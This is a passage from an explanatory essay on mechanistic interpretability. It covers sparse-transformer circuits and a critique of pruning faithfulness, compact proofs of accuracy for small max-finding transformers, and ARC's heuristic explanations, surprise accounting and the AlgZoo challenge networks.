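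### Predicting a failure of the whole model

Another circuit determines whether a list should close with one bracket or two. It marks every opening bracket, and an attention head averages the marks over the text so far. A second head tests whether the average is above a threshold.

Suppose each opening bracket counts as 1 and the threshold is 0.07. In a text of 20 tokens, one bracket gives an average of 0.05 and two give 0.1, so the circuit can distinguish a flat list from a nested one. But if the nested list grows to 40 tokens, its average falls to 0.05 and the circuit closes it with only one bracket.

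Gao and colleagues predicted this mistake from the circuit, and the unpruned model made it on long lists. They also got the model to close a flat list with two brackets by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before it. These results are much better evidence than a low task loss, because the predictions were about the unpruned model on inputs unlike those used for pruning. Dense models of similar ability also made the long-list mistake. They may use the same mechanism, or long lists may be hard for small models.

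This summary simplifies the full bracket circuit. The circuit's six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the description also leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons with another 1,217 edges. In a few places, the researchers removed parts that seemed redundant and strengthened other signals to compensate. They checked one such part by replacing its output with a rescaled copy of an earlier signal. This raised the loss by about 18% of the increase caused by removing the part. They warn that using rescaling freely can hide superposition.

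A third circuit, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string, has only a partial explanation. Each of the three took a researcher about a day, and the team had picked them because they looked simple.

### Smaller circuits at a high price

At the same task loss, circuits in a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense model with similar overall performance. Part of this difference comes from counting edges, so it doesn't show that sparse circuits use one sixteenth as many parts. If a circuit includes ten inputs and ten neurons that receive them, a dense model has 100 edges between them, while a sparse model may have only a few.

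Gao and colleagues found that making a model sparser while keeping its total size fixed gave smaller circuits but worse predictions of text. Making the model wider with the same number of nonzero weights improved both, but they had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable.

They estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an equally capable dense one, both to train and to run. Part of the reason is that scattered nonzero weights generally can't use the specialised circuits that chips have for dense tables of numbers. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations per second on dense tables with those circuits, but only about 60 trillion with the rest of the chip. The researchers don't expect sparse models of this kind ever to match the efficiency of dense ones, so training the most capable models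 this way isn't realistic.

### Bridges to a dense model

Gao and colleagues also tried to use sparse models to explain existing dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside a dense model with the same number of layers. Before every attention and MLP component, they connected the two models with a pair of maps called a bridge. One map converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and the other converts them back.

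The researchers train for accurate translation between the two models, and they also train the sparse model so that hybrids of the two predict the same tokens as the dense model. Each hybrid starts in one model, crosses a bridge and finishes in the other. A four-layer transformer has eight components, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible mixtures of sparse and dense parts, but training covers only those that switch models once.

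To test the connection, the researchers gave the dense model a string that opened with a double quote. In the sparse model, they found how the channel for quote type would change if the string had opened with a single quote. They translated this change through the bridge and added it to the dense model's activations, which made the dense model much more likely to close the string with a single quote. In a second test, they edited a channel that indicates whether a line begins with a word such as "while". The dense model became more likely to put a colon after "return True", though the effect was weaker.

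These edits show that a direction in the dense model's activations affects the choice of mark, and that the sparse model can help find it. They don't show that the dense model computes the kind of mark with two neurons and carries it with one head. As with per-layer transcoders, the two models have to match at every stage, but the sparse model could still compute each step differently. The researchers call the results preliminary.

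### Small circuits that the model doesn't use

In February 2026, a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program repeated the main experiments on models trained on simple stories and concluded that pruning can find circuits that are readable but unfaithful. The researcher counted nodes instead of edges, and sparse models still had smaller circuits than a dense one on two of three tasks. On the third, only some of the sparse models had smaller circuits.

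The most striking test used a nonsensical task. In the ordinary version, the model continues a sentence about Leo with "he" and one about Mia with "she". In the altered version, the right answers were "is" for male names and "when" for female names. Pruning still found a circuit with more than 95% accuracy, though it needed about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the ordinary task.

This can happen because choosing what to delete is a kind of training. Suppose four nodes add 4, 3, −5 and −2 to the score for some word. The total is 0, so the full model neither raises nor lowers the word's score. If we delete the two negative contributions, the score becomes 7. A real model allows far more choices than this. With 1,000 nodes, there are about 2 × 10⁵⁷ ways to choose 30, and the search looks for one that gives the required answers. Earlier research had found that deleting parts of networks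 with random weights could give good performance on image tasks.

OpenAI's test of necessity would help with the nonsense task. The full model can't do the task, so removing the 30 nodes can't destroy that ability. But the researcher also found problems in circuits for tasks the model does perform:

| What the researcher compared | Original model | Pruned circuit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An attention head in the pronoun task | Attends strongly to the name | Attends equally to every token |
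| A node in a task with two names | Positive on male names | Negative on female names |
| A node in a task about question marks | Doesn't distinguish questions at the end of a sentence | Negative on questions, near zero otherwise |
| Accuracy when both names have the same gender | 81% | Close to 0% in many runs |

The pruned pronoun circuit did not need an attention pattern because it kept only value nodes that respond strongly to names and barely to other words, so averaging over every token still gave the name's gender. The circuit's answers would be right, but an explanation based on it would leave out how the original head finds the name. Deleting the value nodes might well harm the original model, so the circuit could pass tests of both sufficiency and necessity.

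The task in the last row uses sentences such as "When Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", where the pronoun should match the first name. In the prompts used for pruning, the two names always had different genders, so a circuit could get the right pronoun by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second name's. The researcher ran the search 100 times with different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of these circuits used only the second rule, which gives the wrong answer whenever the names have the same gender. The original model must mostly use something closer to the first rule.

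Normalisation gives pruned circuits another way to score well. Suppose the final rescaling step gives the residual stream a length of 10. In the full model, the stream has a length of 100, of which 10 units point towards the right word, and rescaling turns these into 1. A small circuit might write only 1 unit in that direction, but if pruning shrinks the stream to a length of 2, rescaling turns that 1 into 5. When the researcher fixed the rescaling at its original strength, the circuits became much larger. They also generalised better to names of the same gender in a larger model but worse in a smaller one, so fixing the rescaling doesn't solve the problem.

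The results don't apply directly to the nine-edge circuit. The researcher mostly used zero ablation because it gave smaller circuits, while Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used mean ablation. In hindsight, the researcher thought mean ablation might have been more faithful, although the pronoun circuit would then have needed about 100 nodes. Gao and colleagues also checked their node descriptions by patching activations. The failure on long lists is further evidence about the unpruned model, and a search for low task loss couldn't have created it.

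They themselves had reported that their circuits fall short of causal scrubbing's standard. When they replaced the ablated nodes with values from random training text instead of averages, good scores were much harder to get. They argue that mean ablation is unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is, because unusual activations should hurt performance far more often than they help. This argument is plausible for a circuit chosen in advance, but less so when a search can try many circuits and keep the ones that benefit from unusual activations.

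A commenter who works on parameter decomposition, the approach Bushnaq and colleagues used, had seen similar problems. They suggested deleting subsets of the unneeded nodes, chosen either at random or by an adversary trying to break the circuit, instead of always deleting all of them. A circuit would then have to keep working whichever of the other nodes were present, not just when all of them were deleted. The commenter added that the adversary should have to choose one subset for a whole batch of inputs, because otherwise it could exploit random noise on single inputs and break faithful circuits too.

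The researcher's criticism is about pruning, so it leaves open whether training with sparse weights makes a network easier to understand. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights, the smallest pieces of a network. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, which is not true of dense models. The paper also counts zero weights as trivially interpretable, so the interpretable share of all weights is much less informative than the share of nonzero weights. If only 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, at least 99.9% of the weights count as interpretable even if none of the nonzero ones can be explained.

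### Circuits of a dozen neurons

The *Sparse Transformer* testbed limits the number of active neurons instead of the number of connections. Each of its five layers has 8,192 MLP neurons, but only the 8 most active can contribute at each token. The model was trained on short children's stories.

Its neurons are much easier to describe than those of an ordinary transformer. In one test, a language model described each neuron from the text that activated it most, then used only that description to identify which of 20 new examples activated the neuron. Half of them did, so guessing would give 50%. Average accuracy over 100 neurons was 86.6%, compared with 60.5% for a dense model that predicts text equally well. A dense model with the same number of neurons reached 66.7%, so extra width explains only a small part of the improvement.

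The circuits are small too. For "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 MLP neurons are enough to keep "eat" at 96% of its original probability with all the others set to zero. Some of the 11 respond to the words "for", "something" and "to", one represents the character's hunger, and later ones promote verbs and then "eat". Setting the hunger neuron to −5 times its usual value made "eat" much less likely and verbs such as "spin" more likely. This supports the description, although a ReLU neuron can't take a negative value on any real input. The circuit contains only MLP neurons, so it doesn't explain how attention heads bring information about hunger to the end of the sentence.

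The researchers looked for circuits on 16 prompts. In 15 of them, 50 neurons or fewer were enough to recover 95% of the original probability, with a median of 12. They also removed each circuit from the full model and measured how much of the probability remained:

| Predicted word | Neurons in circuit | Probability from circuit alone | Probability without circuit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| table | 19 | 96% | 1% |
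| eat | 11 | 96% | 20% |
| treasure | 12 | 95% | 61% |
| mirror | 3 | 96% | 91% |

The three-neuron circuit for "mirror" is the easiest to read and performs well alone, but the model barely depends on it. Even when the circuit has 20 neurons, removing them leaves 63% of the full model's probability for "mirror", which the researchers attribute to redundant pathways. The short description may be true of the three neurons, but it explains very little of why the model predicts "mirror". The "table" circuit has more to read, but the evidence that the model depends on it is much stronger. Each circuit is for a single prompt, so neither result shows how the model predicts these words in other prompts.

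Limiting activity also requires less extra width than limiting connections, at least at this scale. The sparse layers need eight times as many neurons as the layers of a dense model with similar performance. The researchers estimated from 35 models of different widths that cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 requires only about 2.3 times the width to keep the same loss.

They also trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers. It reproduced the outputs fairly closely, with a normalised error of 7.8%, but about 150 sparse neurons accounted for most of a typical dense neuron's activity. One dense neuron responded to a mixture of body parts, verbs after "they", expressions of time, and words such as "again". The dense neurons' weights partly resembled averages of the corresponding sparse neurons' weights, with a cosine similarity of about 0.6. The sparse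 layer therefore describes roughly what the dense layer computes in a readable form, but its individual neurons have no separate counterparts in the dense layer.

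## Complete accounts of very small networks: proofs and mechanistic estimates

The circuits in the previous section are small parts of models that nobody understands as a whole. If a network has a few thousand weights or fewer, we can ask for an explanation of everything it does, but we need a way to tell when that explanation is complete. Researchers have proposed two tests. One is whether the explanation leads to a short proof of how accurate the network is. The other is whether it lets us calculate the accuracy without relying on a sample of the network's answers.

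### A transformer that finds the largest of four numbers

For *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each has one attention head, no MLP and about 8,300 weights. On average, they give the correct answer for 99.92% of the 16,777,216 possible inputs.

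The head in these transformers attends to all four numbers at once, rather than following the tree or the chain. It gives more weight to larger numbers and copies what it attends to into the output. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4, before the head rescales the weights to sum to one. A direct path also carries the last number to the output, but it has little effect.

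For the input 13, 17, 15, 12, the 17 gets about 91% of the attention. The hardest inputs are ones like 17, 16, 16, 16, where the 17 gets 53% and the three 16s share the other 47%. Full attention to a number raises its logit by about 22 relative to the others, so here the logit for 17 is only about 1.5 higher than the logit for 16.

### Turning the explanation into a proof

Each proof combines a program with a mathematical argument. The program calculates a number from a network's weights. The argument shows that, for any weights, this number is no higher than the network's true accuracy. Gross and colleagues measure the length of a proof by how much arithmetic the program does.

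Because the argument covers all possible weights, a wrong explanation can't produce a false guarantee. If the program relies on a pattern that a network doesn't have, the guaranteed accuracy is low. The proofs work like an ablation test that gives the unexplained parts of a network the worst values they could have.

The table shows three proofs, and a version of the last proof that omits one of its tricks. The final column counts the numbers that the program still has to look up because the explanation doesn't predict them.

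| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained numbers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1.1 billion |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |

The brute-force proof runs the network on every input and requires no understanding of it.

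The cubic proof uses the fact that an attention head outputs a weighted average. A mixture of smaller numbers can't push the output further towards a wrong answer than the worst of them could alone, so the program needs to check only inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last (which determines the query) and one other. To cover 3, 7, 5, 2, for example, it checks simpler inputs such as 7, 5, 5, 2 and 3, 3, 7, 2. There are at most 64³, or about 262,000, combinations of three numbers, hence the name "cubic". The guaranteed accuracy is lower than the true accuracy because the program assumes the worst-case order of the numbers, and counts an input as correct only if it can prove that the model is correct on all of its simpler versions.

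The sub-cubic proofs have to avoid even a list of all triples. They use the finding that a number's attention depends on its size and hardly at all on the last number. The program chooses a gap, such as 5, and treats all numbers at least 5 below the largest as one group, assuming the worst about which of them appear. If an input contains a number closer to the largest than that, the program counts it as wrong. With a gap of g, the share of inputs that remain is almost exactly

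((65 − g)/64)⁴,

which is 77% for a gap of 5 and 72% for a gap of 6. The program can vary the gap from case to case, but it always gives up some inputs that the network gets right.

The averaging trick removes a different source of looseness in the bound. Suppose one part of the network adds y to a score and another subtracts y, where y can be anything from 0 to 10. The total is always 0. A program that finds the lowest value of each part separately gets 0 and −10, and concludes that the total could be as low as −10. It can avoid this by moving the term that depends on y from one part into the other before looking for the minimum. This requires knowing which quantities each part mainly depends on, which was learned by studying the network. The trick doubled the guaranteed accuracy with almost no extra arithmetic.

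For four numbers, we can run the brute-force proof, so we learn nothing new about accuracy from the shorter proofs. They become useful for longer inputs. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3. The cubic proof takes less than two minutes and guarantees an accuracy of 88.4% on average, while sampling gives an estimate of about 99.5%.

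### The proof as a grade for the explanation

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using compact proofs to grade mechanistic explanations from any source. A more accurate explanation should give a tighter bound, and a simpler one should give a shorter proof.

The results partly support this. Some sub-cubic proofs assume that the table of attention scores follows a single pattern. The closer a network came to that pattern, the tighter its bound tended to be, although closeness accounted for only 41% of the variation even for the proof strategy with the clearest trend. But when Gross and colleagues compared all their proofs, those that used more understanding gave worse bounds, because they were also shorter, and shortening a proof usually discards information. So a weak bound isn't much evidence against an explanation unless we compare it with bounds from other proofs of similar length.

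The grade also depends on the proof writer's skill. One version of the sub-cubic proof used a standard inequality to bound the errors in its description of the direct path, the part of the network that hardly matters. That version guaranteed an accuracy of 0.0003%, or about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs. A sharper inequality raised the guarantee to 63% for the same network and explanation.

I also hesitate to call the account complete, because the sub-cubic proof leaves about 8,000 numbers unexplained, roughly as many as the network has weights. Half of them come from the copying step, which Gross and colleagues could check only by multiplying out the relevant weights in full.

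### Why small errors weaken a short proof

The table of attention scores is the product of four smaller tables of weights. The strongest pattern in the product is about 620 times as strong as the next. To save arithmetic, a proof can describe the main patterns in each of the four tables and bound the effect of the rest without multiplying it out.

In the network that the researchers studied most closely, the leftovers changed the difference between two attention scores by at most 1.85. Raising a number by 1 adds about 7 to its score on the same scale, so the leftovers are too small to make the head attend more to a smaller number. A proof has to establish this limit, though, and methods that take less computation give much looser ones. The last column is my estimate of the minimum share of inputs that a proof would have to exclude because it couldn't rule out that the head attends more to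 the wrong number.

| Method | Limit on the error | Inputs given up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multiply the leftovers and measure the result | 1.85 | 0% |
| Multiply them, then apply a general inequality | 10.7 | 6% |
| Limit each of the four separately, then multiply the limits | 43 | 33% |

The limit of 43 allows for the case where each table amplifies exactly the errors that the previous one passes on. The real leftovers look like noise and mostly don't line up this way, but Gross and colleagues know of no short argument for why they don't. Multiplying them out to check is the work that the proof was supposed to avoid. As we saw earlier, worst-case errors can grow from level to level. Here they grow inside a single attention head, and a large language model has thousands of heads.

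### Estimating errors instead of bounding them

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded this work, thinks provable guarantees are unworkable for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that a proof has to allow for every way in which parts of a network might interact, including ways irrelevant to the behaviour in question. Proving that something has no pattern is also very hard. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although mathematicians expect it to be true.

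ARC's alternative is a heuristic explanation, which gives a best estimate instead of a guaranteed minimum. The estimate assumes that the unexplained parts of a network are unrelated until somebody points out a connection.

On the input 17, 16, 16, 16, the right answer leads by about 1.5. If 100 small unexplained terms each change the lead by between −0.1 and 0.1, they reduce it by 10 in the worst case, so a proof has to count the input as wrong. If the terms are also independent and spread evenly over that range, their total is typically about 0.6 in either direction and overturns the answer only about 0.5% of the time, so the heuristic explanation gives the network about a 99.5% chance of being right.

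ARC's Gabriel Wu produced an estimate of this kind for the networks that find the largest number. It roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the errors instead of bounding them. ARC reports that the estimate came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did.

The number from a valid proof is never higher than the true accuracy, but an estimate can be wrong in either direction. If a common cause made the 100 terms always equal to one another, they would overturn the answer 42.5% of the time instead of 0.5%. ARC accepts that anyone can revise a heuristic explanation by pointing out structure it missed, and hopes a thorough enough search will make the explanation's conclusions reliable. That is less reassuring if somebody has hidden the structure on purpose. If a four-number network had a planted exception for the input 7, 3, 1, 9, a proof would have to account for it or treat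 that input as wrong, while an estimate could overlook it.

### Surprise accounting

ARC measures the quality of a heuristic explanation in bits of surprise. If something had probability p, its surprise is log₂(1/p), so a coin that lands heads carries 1 bit and a one-in-a-thousand event about 10. An explanation is good if it leaves little to be surprised about, including in the explanation itself:

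total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The surprise of the explanation is the number of times it relies on a detail of the network that could have been different. The surprise given the explanation measures how unlikely the network's behaviour still seems once we accept the explanation.

ARC's example is a circuit of logic gates with eight true-or-false inputs. Each half of the circuit combines all eight inputs through a total of seven "and" and "or" gates, with "not" gates in various places, and a final gate combines the two results. The arrangement looks random, but the output is true for all 256 possible combinations of inputs.

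| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 bits |
| The final gate is an "or" | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 bits |
| Also, the "not" gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 bits |
| Also, each "and" in one half matches an "or" in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 bits |

With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs is like a coin toss. An "or" gate gives true for three quarters of random inputs, so once we know that the final gate is an "or", each output carries log₂(4/3) ≈ 0.415 bits. The patterns in the last two rows make one half of the circuit the exact opposite of the other. In a circuit with two inputs, one half could be "x and y" and the other "not x, or not y". For any inputs, exactly one of these is true, so the final "or" gate always gives true.

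In this case the best explanation is also a proof, though ARC doesn't expect that in general. The third row shows why automating the search could be hard. Noticing the pattern of "not" gates lowers the total by less than a tenth of a bit, and the observation becomes useful only when combined with the next one.

Surprise accounting also suggests when to stop looking for a better explanation. ARC compares the total with the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour, also in bits. For example, choosing the best of a million random networks would be about 20 bits of optimisation. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation, and ARC calls this a full understanding. By this standard, a lookup table is good enough for a network that has only memorised its answers, because no other explanation has a lower total. Nobody knows exactly how many bits of optimisation went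 into a trained network, and the size of its weights gives only an upper limit.

### AlgZoo: ten parameters

In January 2026, ARC released *AlgZoo*, a set of tiny networks, as a challenge to anyone who hopes to understand large ones completely. The networks have 8 to 1,408 parameters and are trained on simple tasks. ARC has spent the most time on those that find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

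These networks read the list one number at a time. Each new number x updates the hidden neurons h by the rule

new h = ReLU(Wh + vx),

where W is a table of weights and v is a list of them. After the last number, a third set of weights turns h into a score for each position. The researchers wanted to explain the accuracy on random numbers from a normal distribution centred on zero.

| Parameters | Hidden neurons | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | Best version written by hand |
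| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 99.99% | 100% |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | 99.99% |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | 99%, with 22 neurons |

In a list of two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one. The handwritten network ends with ReLU(x₂ − x₁) in one neuron and ReLU(x₁ − x₂) in the other. The first position's score is the first neuron minus the second, and the second position's score is the second neuron minus the first. For the list 3, 7, the neurons hold 4 and 0, so the scores are 4 and −4, and the network correctly chooses the first position.

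The trained network does something similar with less tidy weights. Its score for the second position minus its score for the first is

D = ax₁ − bx₂,

and it chooses the second position if D is positive. The values of a and b are always positive, but they depend on which neurons are on. This divides the possible inputs into six regions:

| x₁ | x₂ | Weights | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | Well below x₁ | a > b | Positive |
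| Positive | Close to x₁ | a ≈ b | Same sign as x₁ − x₂, almost always |
| Positive | Well above x₁ | a < b | Negative |
| Negative | Well below x₁ | a < b | Positive |
| Negative | Close to x₁ | a ≈ b | Same sign as x₁ − x₂, almost always |
| Negative | Well above x₁ | a > b | Negative |

Each row takes a line or two to check. In the first row, ax₁ is larger than bx₁ because a is larger than b and x₁ is positive. Next, bx₁ is larger than bx₂ because x₁ is larger than x₂. So D is positive, and the network correctly chooses the second number.

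The network can go wrong only when the numbers are close. In that case, a and b differ by about one part in 2,048, so the network in effect compares x₂ with a number slightly different from x₁. This gives the wrong answer on two thin slivers of the input space, which together make up about 1 in 2π × 2,048, or 1 in 13,000, of all inputs. The measured error rate is nearly the same. Sampling would take tens of thousands of runs to estimate the error rate as accurately as this short calculation does.

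ARC counts about 40 bits of surprise. Checking the signs of the ten weights and the sizes of four of them accounts for 14 bits. Comparing a with b in the four regions away from the diagonal accounts for another 4, and the close match between a and b accounts for 11 in each of the two remaining regions. Almost no surprise is left. Making a and b so nearly equal probably took optimisation during training, so ARC considers it plausible that the optimisation also came to about 40 bits. This is a reasonable guess, but the claim of full understanding depends on it.

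### AlgZoo: 32 and 432 parameters

The same approach quickly comes to need much more computation, because the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of steps. For the 32-parameter network, the researchers used approximate symmetries so that one calculation could cover several regions. They produced two estimates of the network's accuracy, which use different numbers of symmetries and different amounts of computation. Both were roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC believes it "more-or-less" fully understands this network, but is less sure of this than it is for the smaller one.

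In the 432-parameter network, 16 neurons over ten steps could in principle be on or off in 2¹⁶⁰ combinations, so nobody can check them one by one. The researchers looked for features in the neurons instead, and found that two neurons keep track of the largest number so far. If we number the neurons from 0, as ARC does, these are neurons 2 and 4. Here is what they would hold, with idealised weights, as the network reads 3, 7, 5, 2:

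| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 5 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| 2 | 7 | 0 | 7 |

Neuron 2 takes the value of the previous sum, and neuron 4 computes how far the new number exceeds it. This is the same chain of ReLU(b − a) steps as before, and the network learned it from examples.

Three other neurons compare the newest number with a maximum. One uses the maximum of all the numbers so far, and the other two leave out the second and third most recent numbers, respectively. Such leave-one-out maxima are useful for this task because leaving out the largest number gives the second-largest, while leaving out any other number changes nothing. With 3, 7, 5, 2, leaving out each number in turn gives maxima of 7, 5, 7 and 7. ARC's handwritten network computes all ten leave-one-out maxima and reaches 99% accuracy.

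But the handwritten design takes 22 neurons and the trained network has only 16, so the trained network presumably does something else as well. Most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections, and the researchers could not match them to the design. Their descriptions of the first five are also approximate, and the errors matter more for the more complicated neurons. So they can describe part of the network well, but they can't use that description to calculate the network's 95.3% accuracy.

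### Attempts on the 432-parameter network

ARC's challenge is to estimate this accuracy at least as precisely as sampling does with the same amount of computation. Running the network on 1,000 random lists takes about 3 million multiplications and typically gives an estimate within 0.7 percentage points of the true accuracy. A method has to match this on average over many slightly altered copies of the network, so it can't succeed by luck.

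One of several commenters found that four of the neurons closely follow a simple formula based on the largest number so far, the second-largest so far, and how long ago the largest appeared. They described this as far from a complete explanation by ARC's standards.

In a more extensive attempt, a commenter found that removing almost any neuron badly hurts the accuracy. They described the hidden neurons as moving along a spiral over time, so that their position on the spiral indicates when a number appeared. They were then asked to turn this into an estimate of the accuracy. They worked out which neurons stay on after a large input, which reduces the remaining steps to linear algebra, but they weren't sure that this followed the brief and didn't give an estimate.

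None of these attempts met the standard. The longer one also simplified the problem by setting every number except the two largest to zero. The network is right 100% of the time on these simplified lists, so its mistakes on ordinary lists must come from the other eight numbers. An explanation of the simplified case may be correct, but it doesn't explain why accuracy drops to 95.3% on ordinary lists.

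### Who has to follow the explanation

An account of the whole ten-parameter network can be checked with pen and paper in an hour, which meets Filan's standard. Nobody has a checkable account of the 432-parameter network.

In Gross and colleagues' approach, people write a general argument, and a computer does the millions of operations for each network. Nobody has to trust the explanation, because a bad one weakens the bound without making it false. The paper would not yet satisfy a strict proof checker, because it only sketches some of the arguments and leaves rounding errors in computer arithmetic to future work.

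In *Competing with sampling*, ARC expects the structure of most networks to be too complicated for people to understand fully. It therefore envisions explanations in a formal language that may be as long and incomprehensible as the network. An algorithm, rather than a person, would use the explanation to estimate how the network behaves.

ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that every type of network has an algorithm that estimates the average output at least as well as sampling does in the same time. The algorithm would be given the network's weights and a suitable explanation no longer than a constant multiple of the weights' length. Because the explanation could simply contain the answer to a single question, ARC requires the algorithm to do well on average over randomly chosen questions about the network.

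Researchers hope such algorithms will do much better than sampling on trained networks, particularly for rare failures. Suppose a disaster happens only when three independent conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see it. If we know from the network's structure that the conditions are independent, we can estimate the three probabilities separately and multiply them, which takes about 3 million runs.

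The algorithm would not check whether the explanation is true. ARC argues that some useful facts have no short proof, such as the fact that training produced an unusually unlucky set of weights. Checking could also multiply the computation by the number of parameters, which would be too much for a large model. We would have to trust the procedure that writes the explanation as the network trains. Its accuracy would be guaranteed only on average over training runs.

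I think giving up the human reader loses more than the move from proofs to estimates did. A person who reads an explanation can notice things nobody asked about. Gao and colleagues understood how their model counted brackets, and from that they predicted it would close long lists incorrectly. An algorithm that returns the probability of a disaster works only if someone has already defined "disaster" correctly. However, people have not managed to understand even 432 parameters, so if we insist on explanations that people can read, we may have no complete explanations of useful networks.

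It is also unclear what would count as success. ARC requires its estimates to be mechanistic, meaning that they can't rely on untested inputs behaving like tested ones. If a network outputs 1 on 100 tested inputs and its structure suggests an average of 0, a mechanistic estimate uses 1 for those 100 inputs and 0 for all the others, while sampling would estimate an average of 1. In a later post, a researcher at ARC admits that they still have no clear definition of "mechanistic". So even if an algorithm reads the network, people have to judge whether its estimate is based on the network's structure.

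According to the same post, ARC now has an algorithm that estimates the average output of MLPs with random weights more efficiently than sampling. This is evidence that estimating errors can work when a network has no learned structure to explain. The researcher writes that ARC doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial example of a network that does have such structure, and that continued failure on toy problems would be "a huge red flag".
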